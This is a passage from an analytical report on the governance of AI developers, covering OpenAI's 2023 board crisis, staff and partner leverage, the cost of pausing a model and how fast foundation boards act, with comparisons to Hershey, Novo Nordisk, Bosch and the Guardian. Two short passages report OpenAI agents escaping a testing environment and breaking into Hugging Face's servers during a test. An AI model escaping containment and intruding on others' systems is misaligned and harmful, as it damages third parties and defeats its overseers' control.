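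Other evidence suggests that concerns about safety contributed to the dismissal. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Murati testified that Altman once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that the directors feared Altman was selling products too hastily.

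Sutskever's testimony weakens the example about the safety board. His memo included the example, but he admitted that he had relied on Murati's account and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

The review probably separates trust from safety too sharply. OpenAI's outside directors could not test its models themselves, so they depended on Altman to tell them about the risks. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board in that position cannot oversee safety properly, even without evidence that any particular model is dangerous. Most plausibly, the directors acted because they distrusted Altman, and their distrust mattered so much because they were responsible for safety.

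Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to mislead the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether he had deceived the board, because the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, as The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reports.

### How the staff could overrule the board

OpenAI's employees had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but they could leave. An AI developer's current models lose much of their value when a competitor releases better ones, so the company depends on the people who know how to build the next generation. Those people can easily leave, because California courts do not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

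An employee who resigns alone has little effect on the company and gives up any unvested shares, which are earned only by staying longer. But if nearly everyone else is leaving, staying may be riskier, because shares in a company without researchers could be almost worthless. Each person's best choice therefore depends on what the others do, and a public letter with hundreds of names lets everyone see that the others are ready to leave.

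The staff also needed somewhere to go, and Microsoft offered them jobs at matching pay. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology, so they would not have had to start from nothing. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a competitor or joining Google or Musk's company, so he had a good commercial reason to make the offer even if nobody accepted it.

Many employees also had money at stake that week. OpenAI was arranging for Thrive Capital and others to buy shares from staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early in 2023. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

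Employees may have signed for reasons other than money. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his shares, and in 2026 he estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News. Murati had serious complaints about Altman but thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. Someone who cared only about the mission might have signed to prevent that. Still, the letter was easy for employees to sign because both their financial interest and their loyalty to Altman favored it.

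The threat may also have been partly a bluff. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that few wanted to work at Microsoft. Signing a letter is also much easier than resigning. But if the threat was real, refusing to give in would have left the directors in charge of a company with almost no staff.

That outcome would have been bad for the mission as well as for investors. The researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no charity controlled the board. Toner's argument that destroying OpenAI could serve its mission would have made more sense if the work had been likely to stop or slow.

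Fried and Reiter think even the actual outcome made OpenAI less safe, because Altman stayed while safety-minded researchers, including Murati and Sutskever, later left to start competing companies. But the dismissal may not have caused those departures. Sutskever testified that he left in 2024 because he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better.

### Is the threat still as strong?

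OpenAI's staff have much more money at stake now. The company's valuation in November 2026 was more than 14 times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. In October 2025 employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion.

People who have already sold millions of dollars of shares can afford to resign for a cause or a leader they believe in. Those who still hold most of their shares would lose a great deal if a crisis ruined the company, so they have a strong reason to want it over quickly, and the quickest way is usually for the board to give in to the staff's demands.

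Employees can generally keep vested shares when they leave. Sutskever's have gained value since he left. Under OpenAI's earlier exit agreements, former employees could lose vested equity if they criticised the company, but OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024 after they became public.

Anthropic's stock market listing lets its staff sell vested shares without waiting for the company to arrange a buyer, once the usual restrictions on selling after a listing expire. The dismissal of a chief executive would therefore be less likely to come just before a sale that everyone was counting on. But the staff would see the share price fall as soon as investors heard the news.

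Competitors are also still willing to hire whole groups of people:

- In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, and agreed to pay the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology. This suggests that Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff four months earlier was realistic.
- In 2025 Meta recruited several of OpenAI's leading researchers. Altman said that it had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.
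- In January 2026 Murati's own company, Thinking Machines Lab, parted with its technology chief, Barret Zoph. OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired him and two of his colleagues.

OpenAI kept working after Meta hired away some of its top researchers, so an AI developer can survive the loss of a few prominent people. A board has more to fear if an entire research group leaves at once. OpenAI now employs thousands of people, which makes a letter signed by nearly everyone less likely and a job offer to all of them much more expensive. But a board would probably reconsider if even a few hundred researchers and engineers threatened to leave, and more companies can afford to hire that many than in 2023.

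### Why the older companies are less exposed

If Hershey's managers resigned, the company would still own its brands, recipes and factories. Novo Nordisk would still own its obesity drug patents and the plants that make the drugs, and a competitor that hired its scientists could not legally copy them. Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive in 2025 and announced a few months later that it would cut about 9,000 jobs, roughly 11% of its workforce. A company that depended on its staff as heavily as OpenAI did in 2023 could hardly have done the same.

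The law also makes it harder for European staff to leave as a group. A German employer can bar a former employee from competing with it for up to two years if the contract says so and the employer pays at least half the person's previous earnings. OpenAI could not have used such a contract in California.

Staff at Novo Nordisk and Bosch have a formal say in running the company. Danish law lets employees of all but small companies elect up to half as many directors as the shareholders do. At Novo Nordisk they therefore fill about a third of the board, too few to block a decision on their own.

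Bosch's employees have more power because German law gives employees and their unions half the seats on the supervisory board of a company that size. The board appoints and dismisses the top managers. The first vote on a dismissal needs a two-thirds majority. If that vote fails, a mediation committee has a month to make a proposal, and the board then votes again by simple majority. In a tie, the chair, who normally comes from the owners' side, gets a second vote. The owners' representatives can therefore remove a chief executive whom the staff support, but they have to hear the objections first.

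Sutskever testified that he had not expected OpenAI's staff "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal. An elected employee on the board might have told him that they would. But Sutskever also kept his memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and an employee director who supported Altman might have warned him. The German procedure is therefore better suited to an open disagreement than to a case where the board suspects its chief executive of misleading it.

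The Guardian is the closest of the four to an AI developer in this respect, since readers pay for the work of particular journalists. In December 2024 its staff went on strike for the first time in more than 50 years, to oppose the sale of its Sunday sister paper, the Observer, to Tortoise Media, a much smaller digital company. They saw the sale as a betrayal of the Scott Trust's duty to protect the paper.

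The first walkout lasted 48 hours, and the trust approved the sale in principle the day after it ended. The journalists struck for another two days the following week, and the owner signed the contract with Tortoise a few days after that. The sale closed in April 2025.

The strike failed for reasons that help explain the different outcome at OpenAI. No competitor had offered to hire the Guardian's journalists as a group, and few British newspapers were hiring on that scale. The journalists planned to return to work, so the strike could disrupt the paper for a few days but would not leave it without staff. The Scott Trust also had an endowment to draw on and no outside investors demanding a settlement.

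The comparison is limited because the Guardian's staff were objecting to a sale, not the dismissal of a leader. The Scott Trust takes more care over their views on leadership. Before it appointed Katharine Viner as editor in 2015, the journalists held an advisory ballot, and Viner won just over half of the first-choice votes. A board that learns whom the staff will follow before it appoints a leader is less likely to be surprised by their loyalties in a crisis.

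### Can staff defend the mission?

Employees might also use the same power to protect a mission that the board is neglecting. They often learn about a danger before the directors do, and many joined an AI developer because of its stated purpose. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

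OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is a less hopeful example. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the dispute came after a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

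One of the researchers, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Another, Mikita Balesni, had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak and Jasmine Wang for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three warned OpenAI's safety oversight groups in a letter that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

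OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give details, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was fair. Altman's dismissal threatened everyone's shares, and Microsoft was ready to hire everyone who objected. The researchers' dismissal, by contrast, did not threaten their colleagues' wealth, and OpenAI could keep building and selling models without them.

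Safety-minded employees also tend to leave one at a time. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI. Rosie Campbell, who belonged to one of them, testified that she could have looked for another post at the company but left because she saw no opportunity to do the work she wanted. Each such departure makes the remaining staff less likely to resist similar decisions.

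People who resign can do more for a mission if they build something elsewhere. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. They took some of OpenAI's concern for safety with them but also created another competitor in the race to build powerful AI. It is hard to say whether this made the world safer.

At Anthropic, the Class E vote appears to let employees join the founders in overruling the Trust. If the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, his supporters could use that vote instead of threatening to resign. This would be less destructive than what happened at OpenAI, because the company would keep its researchers whoever won.

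A formal vote would also help employees who agreed with the Trust. In 2023 an OpenAI employee who supported the board could only decline to sign a letter that almost everyone else was signing publicly. At Anthropic, employees who supported the trustees could help defeat a vote to overrule them, especially if the ballot were secret. But some of Amodei's supporters might resign anyway if they lost. A vote would therefore protect the Trust better on issues that divide the staff than on the dismissal of a leader whom nearly all of them support.

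### What would a board need in order to win?

A board can remove a popular leader, even at a company where staff have forced an earlier board to back down. In 2014 the directors of Market Basket, an American supermarket chain, dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. Workers stopped deliveries, customers stayed away, and within about two months the relatives who controlled the board agreed to sell him their shares. In 2025 a different board suspended Demoulas and several of his allies, announced an investigation and dismissed him a few months later, and the shops stayed open. The case suggests that such preparation matters, although a supermarket's staff cannot all move to a competitor in a week.

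OpenAI's directors prepared badly for Altman's dismissal. Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year, yet he called the board's process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences his memo described, and he did not know of any other director who had. An outside investigation before the dismissal would have given the board evidence to show employees, who instead had to choose between a vague statement and Altman's account.

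The directors also needed a successor who would publicly defend the decision. Murati had helped persuade them that Altman was a problem, but Toner complained that Murati would not say so to her own team. In Toner's words, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati thought the board's process was neither trustworthy nor transparent. The directors should have settled this disagreement before naming her chief executive.

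The staff's financial concerns would have been easier to deal with. The board could have promised that the share sale would go ahead and asked the buyers to confirm it before announcing the dismissal. It could also have offered Altman generous terms for leaving quietly and encouraging the staff to stay. He might have considered them, since he told Murati in a text during the crisis that he was still willing to walk away if that would help.

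Microsoft was the board's hardest problem. If the directors had consulted Nadella first, he might have warned Altman or refused to cooperate, but surprising him made him more likely to side with Altman. A clause in the partnership contract against hiring OpenAI's staff could have helped, though American competition law restricts such agreements, and other companies could still have made offers.

Thorough preparation also makes it harder for a board to keep its plans secret. If investigators interview dozens of employees, word will probably leak, and a chief executive who hears about it can begin to organise support. The board would therefore do better to suspend the chief executive at the start, with a named successor and a date for the findings, than to run a long secret inquiry or dismiss the chief executive suddenly.

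Even a careful board would need some of the staff to agree with it, not a majority but enough of the researchers and engineers who could build the next model. They would be more likely to stay if the board could show them a specific danger than if it asked them to trust its judgement of someone's character. If a board's concern is one dangerous model, it may do better to delay the release and keep the chief executive. Few people resign over a delay, and a competitor cannot hire away the entire staff by promising them the same boss while that boss is still at the company.

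## What power do partners with compute and technology rights have?

A partner that supplies an AI developer's computing power, or holds rights to its technology, can limit what a controlling body achieves even if the partner has no vote. If the OpenAI Foundation halted a new model, Microsoft could keep selling its own models and OpenAI's earlier ones, and OpenAI would still owe Microsoft for cloud services. Anthropic's partners have fewer known rights to its technology, but Anthropic depends on their chips and data centres. Hershey, Bosch and Novo Nordisk are less exposed because they largely own their factories and the technology used there.

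### Why a partner is different from a shareholder

A shareholder who dislikes a board's decision can vote against it, sue or sell their shares. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI but has more options than an ordinary shareholder, because it rents computing power to OpenAI through its Azure cloud, sells OpenAI's models to business customers and uses them in its own products under a licence. It also competes with OpenAI, and in June 2026 it presented advanced models of its own (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*).

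Most of this power comes from contracts. A controlling body can outvote a shareholder, but it cannot rewrite a contract without the other side's consent. Microsoft has never had a vote on OpenAI's board, and it gave up its observer seat there in July 2024. But because of their earlier contracts, OpenAI had to reach an agreement with Microsoft before it could restructure in 2025. Microsoft's rights to the technology also strengthened its 2023 job offer to OpenAI's staff.

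Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. According to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, and more than it earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%. Cutting OpenAI off would do Microsoft great harm, so Microsoft is more likely to use its power in negotiations than to refuse service outright.

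A partner can also exert power in less drastic ways. Microsoft warns investors in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), that it may change capacity allocations, priorities and prices while computing power is scarce. A developer that received its chips three months late would feel the effect even if nobody had broken a contract.

### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI (2025) summarised its terms.

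In the October 2025 deal, Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, and that stake was worth roughly $135 billion at the time. It was slightly larger than the Foundation's 26%, but it did not let Microsoft appoint any directors. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, reports that Microsoft gave the same percentage and value in its accounts for the year to June 2026. If Microsoft bought no shares in OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, its stake has fallen to about 23%.

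Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs to 2032 and excludes consumer hardware. It covers models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails". The licence was exclusive until AGI. Until then, OpenAI also had to use only Azure for its API, which other companies use to build on its models.

The agreement sets separate terms for research, letting Microsoft use OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models until 2030 or the arrival of AGI, whichever comes first. These research rights include models that OpenAI intends only for internal use. They do not include model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run, but Microsoft kept its separate rights to those. Rights to the weights are much stronger than permission to send questions to a service that OpenAI can switch off.

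OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. It also agreed to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period.

Each side gained some freedom in return. OpenAI could buy computing power from other suppliers without offering Microsoft the business first, because Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on those contracts. OpenAI could also develop some products with other companies, serve American national security customers on any cloud, and publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI arrived, it had to keep its models below a size limit, measured in computing power.

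Several of these terms depended on who could declare that AGI had arrived. Previously, OpenAI alone could decide this, and Fortune (2025) describes that decision as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Under the October agreement, an independent expert panel had to confirm any such claim.

That protected Microsoft from a declaration made for commercial reasons. But it also weakened the Foundation, because OpenAI's board could no longer use its own judgement to stop a partner from profiting from the technology when it became most powerful.

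### What changed in 2026

The October terms lasted six months. In February 2026 Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon has since paid the full amount and holds about 5% of OpenAI.

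On 27 April Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. There is no public sign of another amendment, and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reported in late October that the $250 billion commitment still stood.

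| Term | October 2025 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models and products | Microsoft has a licence to 2032, exclusive until AGI | Licence to 2032, not exclusive |
| Research methods | Microsoft has rights until AGI or 2030 | Not covered in the April announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | 20% until 2030, up to an undisclosed total |
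| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API products on Azure only | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first |
| Azure purchases | Another $250 billion | Unchanged |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Allowed, with a size limit if it uses OpenAI's technology | Allowed; the April announcement does not cover the limit |

The 20% figure comes from *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, which also notes that the companies have not disclosed the cap.

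The amendment also removed most of what remained of the AGI clause. OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". As recently as February, the two companies had said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged (Willison, 2026). The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone. The panel might still matter for research methods and the size limit, if those terms survive.

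OpenAI gained a good deal commercially from the amendment, since it can now reach customers who use Amazon's or Google's cloud. The Foundation gained less, because it still cannot end Microsoft's licence before 2032 by deciding that the technology has become too powerful to share.

### Anthropic's partners

Anthropic has given its largest partners, Amazon and Google, non-voting Class N shares. According to its prospectus, these shares generally become ordinary voting stock if the partners sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. A contract also limits Google to 15% of the company, according to Fortune (2026).

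Both companies also supply computing capacity that Anthropic needs to operate. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip company Broadcom. Five gigawatts is about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Amazon agreement is a ten-year commitment worth more than $100 billion, according to InterCapital.

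Much of the money that partners invest probably returns to them as payment for computing. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by 2025 through notes that convert into non-voting stock. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon has also arranged a credit facility that lets Anthropic borrow more as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of compute. The facility expires 30 months after the listing. Amazon is thus Anthropic's shareholder, lender and supplier.

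In April 2026 Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depends on milestones. The same month, Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more on similar conditions, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Paying in instalments gave SoftBank leverage over OpenAI in 2025, and these conditional payments could give Google and Amazon leverage over Anthropic. But Anthropic has a large cash reserve, which makes it easier to do without the money.

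Anthropic's reliance on particular chips is harder to undo. Amazon designs Trainium chips, and Google designs TPUs. Engineers have to adapt and tune a model's software for each type, so moving a large model from one to another takes time and spare capacity. Both companies also develop models that compete with Claude.

Some of Anthropic's hardware belongs to companies that exist only to own it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a planned deal in which such a company would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Forkast puts all such borrowing at $71 billion. Amazon might let Anthropic postpone a payment to preserve a long relationship, but bondholders who want only their interest have less reason to do so.

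### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities in several countries have examined these partnerships, and they generally asked whether the partner had gained enough influence for the deal to count as a merger.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had acquired "material influence" over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control of it. The European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control.

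In November 2024 the British authority found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Two months earlier it had closed its Amazon case without deciding how much influence Amazon had, because Anthropic's British business was too small to fall under the merger rules.

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on all three partnerships. They found that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. Some partners also had rights to consultation or exclusivity, and could see confidential technical and business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

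These findings should give a controlling body only limited comfort, because a partner with far less than legal control can still make a safety decision expensive or partly ineffective. The British finding on Microsoft shows that a partner can have real influence without a board vote. The authorities also reached their conclusions before the agreements of 2025 and 2026, which loosened some ties between developers and partners but greatly expanded others.

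### If the controlling body orders a pause

Suppose OpenAI has finished training a new model, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halts its release for six months.

Microsoft could keep using and selling the models OpenAI had already released. It could also improve its own models and offer them to customers who had been waiting for OpenAI's new one. Microsoft also owns part of Anthropic, so it would recover some of what it lost if customers left OpenAI for Anthropic. In the three months to June 2026, it recorded gains of $3.2 billion on its Anthropic stake and $3.4 billion on OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*.

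Whether Microsoft could use the halted model is less clear. If it counts as a model under the main licence, Microsoft may have rights to it until 2032. If the pause makes it a model for internal use only, it might instead fall under the research terms, whose current status is unknown. Microsoft would have good reasons, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits, not to release a model that OpenAI had publicly called dangerous. But the committee's authority comes from OpenAI's agreement with California, and nothing public suggests that it binds Microsoft.

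In late 2022, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India results from an early version of GPT-4 without approval from a safety board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it to The New York Times in 2024. The test was small, and there is no evidence that it harmed anyone, but it shows why a controlling body might want its right to stop a model written into the partner's contract.

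OpenAI would still have to pay its bills during the pause. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, it would pay Microsoft about $20 billion over six months. Part of that is the revenue share, which falls with sales, so if the pause cost OpenAI $5 billion in sales, it would owe Microsoft $1 billion less. But if OpenAI would have reached the cap before 2030 anyway, the pause would only delay some of the payments.

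Cloud costs are less flexible. OpenAI would still need computing power to serve existing customers and would still have to buy the promised $250 billion of Azure services. At $40 billion a year, that would take more than six years, even if all its payments counted towards the total. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much OpenAI must buy each year. If the Foundation stopped training as well as the release, OpenAI might have to pay for chips it was not using, though it could use some of them for safety research.

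If the Trust's directors at Anthropic held back a new version of Claude, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could presumably keep selling earlier versions through their clouds. But none of the three is known to have a licence to Anthropic's models like the one Microsoft has to OpenAI's, so the directors seem better able than OpenAI's board to keep a new model from a partner, though they could not stop Google and Amazon from releasing their own models.

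Anthropic would owe roughly $35 billion under its computing contracts over six months, if it paid evenly through the year. Its contract with SpaceX is more flexible. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which relays CNBC's account of SpaceX's prospectus. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a six-month pause, it would save about $3.75 billion but lose capacity that it might not get back when the pause ended. SpaceX, which owns the maker of the competing chatbot Grok, could use the same clause to leave Anthropic short of computing power.

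Both developers could afford a six-month pause on one model. Its effect on safety is less certain, and depends partly on facts that are not public:

- whether Microsoft's licence covers a finished model that OpenAI has decided not to release
- whether OpenAI can make Microsoft stop using a model that turns out to be dangerous after its release
- how far either developer can postpone its purchases of computing power
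- whether a pause would delay the investments that Google and Amazon have tied to milestones

The second of these matters most. OpenAI can delay releasing a new model by keeping it on its own computers, but the Foundation may be unable to stop the use of a dangerous model that is already in Microsoft's products.

### Factories, patents and Kit Kat

If Hershey's trust wanted the company to stop making a chocolate bar, Hershey could generally close the production line. No partner would have the right to keep making the bar from Hershey's recipe. Hershey would still have to pay for some cocoa it had ordered, but it could use the cocoa in other products.

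Hershey's Kit Kat licence is the nearest exception. Hershey makes Kit Kat in the United States under licence from Nestlé, which sells it in most of the rest of the world. Hershey originally agreed the licence with Rowntree, a British company that Nestlé bought in 1988, and it has no end date. But Hershey must sell a minimum amount, so it could lose one of its most popular brands if it paused sales for long enough. Hershey would also lose the licence if another company bought it. This made Hershey less attractive to every buyer except Nestlé when the trust tried to sell the company in 2002.

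Nestlé therefore had some influence over a decision as large as the sale of Hershey without holding a vote, which supports the argument that contracts can matter as much as shares. But Hershey licenses a brand from its partner, whereas OpenAI licenses technology it created to Microsoft. Nestlé cannot make Hershey's own bars, and Hershey would survive the loss of Kit Kat.

Novo Nordisk has depended on an outside supplier, Catalent, for its important obesity drug Wegovy. Soon after the drug's US launch in 2021, problems at a Catalent factory in Belgium held up supplies. Novo Holdings later bought Catalent for $16.5 billion. The OpenAI Foundation could hardly buy Microsoft, which made a profit of $134 billion last year.

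A suppler can also disrupt Bosch without owning shares in it. In autumn 2025, a political dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia interrupted deliveries of simple chips, and Bosch had to cut working hours at some of its factories. The chips were cheap, but Bosch could not replace them quickly. However, Nexperia had no rights to Bosch's designs and did not compete with it for customers.

All three older companies have therefore had to deal with a powerful supplier or licensor, but none has faced a single partner that supplied its main input, owned a large stake, held rights to its most valuable technology and sold a competing product. Their controlling bodies' decisions took effect largely because the companies owned the assets involved.

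### Do competing suppliers solve the problem?

Both developers now buy computing power from several companies, so no single supplier can dictate terms. Besides Amazon, Google and SpaceX, Anthropic uses Microsoft's cloud, AMD's chips and a data centre in Norway, according to Forkast. If one supplier threatened to withhold capacity over a safety decision, Anthropic could move some of its work elsewhere.

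OpenAI's recent history supports this argument. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal in October 2025, and OpenAI made its deal with Amazon a few months later. By the end of April 2026, Microsoft had given up its exclusive licence too. Other pressures may have contributed, but Microsoft, once OpenAI's only cloud provider, accepted much weaker terms after OpenAI had an alternative.

Having several suppliers helps a controlling body most when one of them wants something the others do not. It helps much less with a pause, because all the suppliers earn money when the developer trains and sells more models. Having more suppliers may even make a pause more expensive, since each long contract adds to what the developer must pay during the pause. A developer that wanted to be able to pause would do better with contracts like SpaceX's, which it can leave at short notice, though it would probably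 pay more for them and run a greater risk of losing capacity.

The suppliers are also not entirely separate, because Amazon and Microsoft each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. And competition among suppliers doesn't shorten a licence that a partner already has. Even if OpenAI moved all its computing to other companies, Microsoft would still have rights to OpenAI's models until 2032.

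## Can a foundation board act fast enough in an AI crisis?

A foundation board can act within weeks, or within a day if it already has the legal power and knows what is happening. That was fast enough for Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose crises were about selling a company and choosing its directors. AI developers release major models every few months, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models took only days to break into another company's systems during a test. But staff had noticed warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in, and a faster board would have made no difference unless someone had told it about those signs.

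### Eight weeks at Hershey

In 2002 the Hershey Trust decided to sell its controlling stake in Hershey because its school depended so heavily on one company's shares. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reconstructs the resulting dispute day by day.

| Date in 2002 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25 July | The Wall Street Journal reveals the plan, and Hershey's shares rise from $62.50 to $78.30 |
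| 2 August | Opponents hold a public rally |
| 7 August | The trustees meet all day and decide to continue |
| 12 August | Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, asks a court to make any sale subject to its approval |
| 23 August | Fisher asks the court to block a sale while it considers the case |
| 4 September | The judge blocks the sale, one day after the hearing |
| 17 September | The trustees vote ten to seven to reject every bid, including $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley |
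| 18 September | The shares fall to $65.00, and an appeal court upholds the judge's order |
| 14 November | Fisher announces that ten trustees will leave |

The Hershey trustees abandoned their plan to sell the company 54 days after the public first heard of it. Opponents had time to organise because selling a large company is slow. Bids were not due until 14 September, ten days after the judge's order, so the court could step in before anything irreversible happened.

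The attorney general was also running for governor, which gave him an unusual reason to hurry. According to the Journal's first story, his office had earlier urged the trust to diversify. He then opposed the sale and ran television advertisements claiming he had saved more than 6,000 jobs. The state might have taken longer in a year without an election, or over a less visible decision.

Klick and Sitkoff estimated the cost of the dispute with an event study, which compares a share's movement on a given day with the movement expected from the wider market's performance. The difference, called the "abnormal return", was more than 25% when the plan became public and almost minus 12% when the trustees dropped it. They put the loss to all shareholders at roughly $2.7 billion and the cost to the trust at about $850 million.

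This is strong evidence that investors wanted a sale. Fisher's lawyers had wrongly told the appeal court that nothing suggested the shares would be priced differently without a sale. But the share price does not measure everyone's interests, since a buyer might have profited partly by cutting jobs in the town. Kurie thinks a sale to Wrigley would almost certainly have meant relocation or downsizing, although Wrigley had promised to keep the local factories open.

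People also dispute whether the town's interests should have counted. The trust deed named only the school, whose costs the trust's income had always covered. Fisher argued that the public was the true beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust* calls the handling of the case outrageous and says it inverted the basic principles of trust law. An outsider can evidently intervene quickly, but people may still disagree decades later about whether the intervention was right.

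Pennsylvania then slowed any future sale with a law of November 2002, which requires the trustees to notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove that the sale is necessary. Delay helps people who want to keep a company as it is, but it would not help a board that needed to stop something already under way.

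### Hershey in 2016 and Novo Nordisk in 2025

The next overhaul of the Hershey Trust's board took about half a year. In February 2016 the attorney general's office accused the trust of breaking an earlier agreement on pay and conflicts of interest, and wanted several trustees to leave. The two sides settled in late July. Long-serving trustees agreed to leave in stages, and the settlement limited future terms to ten years.

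Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, offered about $23 billion for Hershey on 30 June, during these talks. It promised to move to Hershey, Pennsylvania, and take the company's name. Just Food suggested that a new trust board might be more open to a takeover, but Mondelez gave up at the end of August. The trust could not agree to a sale quickly while it was replacing its own members, and the delay probably helped keep Hershey independent.

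Novo Nordisk's foundation moved faster in 2025. By May the company's shares had lost more than half their value in under a year, as the American drug maker Eli Lilly took some of its obesity-drug customers. On 16 May Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive would leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer.

The foundation and the company's directors then disagreed about how many directors to replace and how soon. On 21 October Novo Nordisk announced that its chair and six other directors would leave. Shareholders elected new directors, with Sørensen as chair, at a special meeting on 14 November, 24 days later. Danish law requires at least three weeks' notice of such a meeting, so most of that wait was legally required. Other shareholders had time to object but could not outvote the foundation, which held most of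 the votes.

Sørensen was Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, so the foundation did not have to rely on the managers to explain what was going wrong. Even so, it acted only after the company's share price had been falling for most of a year. The foundation needed less than a month to change the board, but much longer to decide to do it.

It is too early to judge the new board by its results. Novo Nordisk launched a pill version of Wegovy in January 2026. The next month it forecast that sales and operating profit would fall by 5% to 13% that year, excluding currency effects, and its shares dropped sharply. The pill and most of the price pressure predated the new directors. Drugs take years to develop, so the directors' own decisions may not show in the company's sales until the 2030s.

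### How quickly AI developers release models

The fight over Hershey's sale lasted about as long as the gap between recent model releases at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by July 2026, an average of about two months per version number. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 ten weeks later.

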